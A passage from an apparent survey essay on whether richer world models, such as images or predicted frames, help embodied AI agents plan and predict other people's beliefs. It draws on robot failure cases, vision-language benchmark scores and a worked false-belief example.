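- In RoboDojo, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in one camera's view. The peg was not through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. A second view or a measurement of depth could have shown this.
- In a simulated apartment, it opened a refrigerator to put milk away, turned to carrying fruit, and left the door open for 465 seconds. A few words would have recorded the open door, so a richer medium isn't the obvious remedy.
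- In the same apartment, where time kept running while it thought, it decided correctly to turn off the burner once an egg had set. By the time it did so, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred. It needed to predict how the egg would look when its action took effect.

The last case is the best argument here for a world model, but it required only the simple prediction that an egg keeps cooking. Plug insertion is more likely to benefit from richer states, because success depends on small differences in position and contact that are hard to describe in words and hard to see. Nobody has yet shown that generating an image of the next frame would help.

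Seeing well and acting well are also different skills. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 cases in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* Qwen-Max nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on spatial questions (68.9% and 69.4%) but completed far fewer of the planning tasks (36.9% and 80.3%). Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score for moving objects with a robot arm, 47.8%, but completed only 48.4% of the planning tasks. The planning and robot-arm scores come from one attempt per task, and the limits on execution differed between some batches. Even so, differences in perception alone can't easily explain the 43-point planning gap between Qwen-Max and GPT-6 Astra.

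### Predicting what someone else will do

An agent that shares a kitchen with people also has to predict what they will do. Hu and Shu use "level-0" for an agent model of one's own decisions, such as the tray robot's, and "level-1" for an agent model of someone else's. Psychologists call the ability to form level-1 models theory of mind.

Suppose that Ana leaves her keys in a drawer, and Ben later moves them to a shelf while she is across the room. She will look for them on the shelf if she saw the move, and in the drawer if she didn't. Ana is at (0, 0) and the shelf is at (4, 2), in metres, and a tall wardrobe at x = 2 stretches from y = 0.5 to y = 2. The line from Ana to the shelf passes through (2, 1), so the wardrobe blocks her view, and she still believes that the keys are in the drawer.

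A level-1 model can also work backwards from an action to a goal:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) · P(goal, belief)

Suppose Ana's keys are on the shelf, but she believes they are in the drawer. Her scarf hangs by the door, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want the keys or the scarf. Given her belief, she would walk to the drawer 90% of the time if she wanted the keys and 10% of the time if she wanted the scarf. If she walks to the drawer, the probability that she wants the keys is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. An observer who ignored her false belief would expect her to go to the shelf for the keys, and would probably conclude that she wanted the scarf.

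The physical layout matters in this example because it determines what Ana could see. An observer can work that out from a picture or a list of coordinates, but not from the sentence "there is a wardrobe in the room". After that, one sentence is enough to record Ana's belief. Richer states might therefore help most with perceiving what other people see, where they look and how they react, and less with reasoning about their beliefs afterwards.

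### Tests with video and text

Few tests can show whether richer states improve the prediction of other agents. *CoMMET* (2026) notes that most theory-of-mind benchmarks use only written stories and ask single questions, with no interaction. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two benchmarks that combine video and text. MMToM-QA shows a person in a simulated home and asks which of two beliefs or goals is more likely. MuMA-ToM shows two agents interacting, and puts some information only in the video and some only in the text, so a model has to use both.

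*PsycheMME* (2026), which tests social understanding more broadly, compared what models could do with each kind of input on the same 1,000 questions.

| Score (%) | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniCPM-V4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options only | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| With a transcript of the speech | 67.0 | 60.1 |
| With the video frames | 73.4 | 65.7 |
| With both | 76.5 | 69.7 |

Video raised the two models' scores by 9.4 and 8.5 points over the question alone, about three times as much as the transcript did. This is the clearest evidence here that visual input helps a model understand people. However, both models got most of their score from the question alone, as Kancheti and colleagues' models did on some spatial questions with a blank picture. The transcript also leaves out everything that nobody said aloud, so a written description of what people did would be a fairer comparison, but this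 test didn't include one.

Results on another benchmark, *GridToM*, point the other way. It asks about people with true beliefs and people with false ones. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, given video and text together, answered 100% of the basic false-belief questions correctly but only 16.8% of the true-belief ones. A model that assumed everyone was mistaken would produce almost the same pattern, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Doubao followed what each person saw. Language models given only text did relatively well on the true-belief questions.

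Other benchmarks also suggest that models use video poorly. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply when models get only the video, on benchmarks such as EgoToM. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes MOMENTS, a set of questions about short films. Vision generally helped models answer these questions, but they struggled to combine it with the other information.

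There is little evidence that images help models predict other agents, and even less for images the models generate themselves. These comparisons change what a model receives, so they can't show whether drawing the room from Ana's position would help it predict where she will look. There is limited evidence that an explicit model of the agent helps. Hu and Shu cite an experiment on MMToM-QA in which language models inferred people's mental states better when they served as the planner inside a model of the person than when asked directly what the person was thinking. The gain came from structuring the reasoning, and the planner was still a language model.
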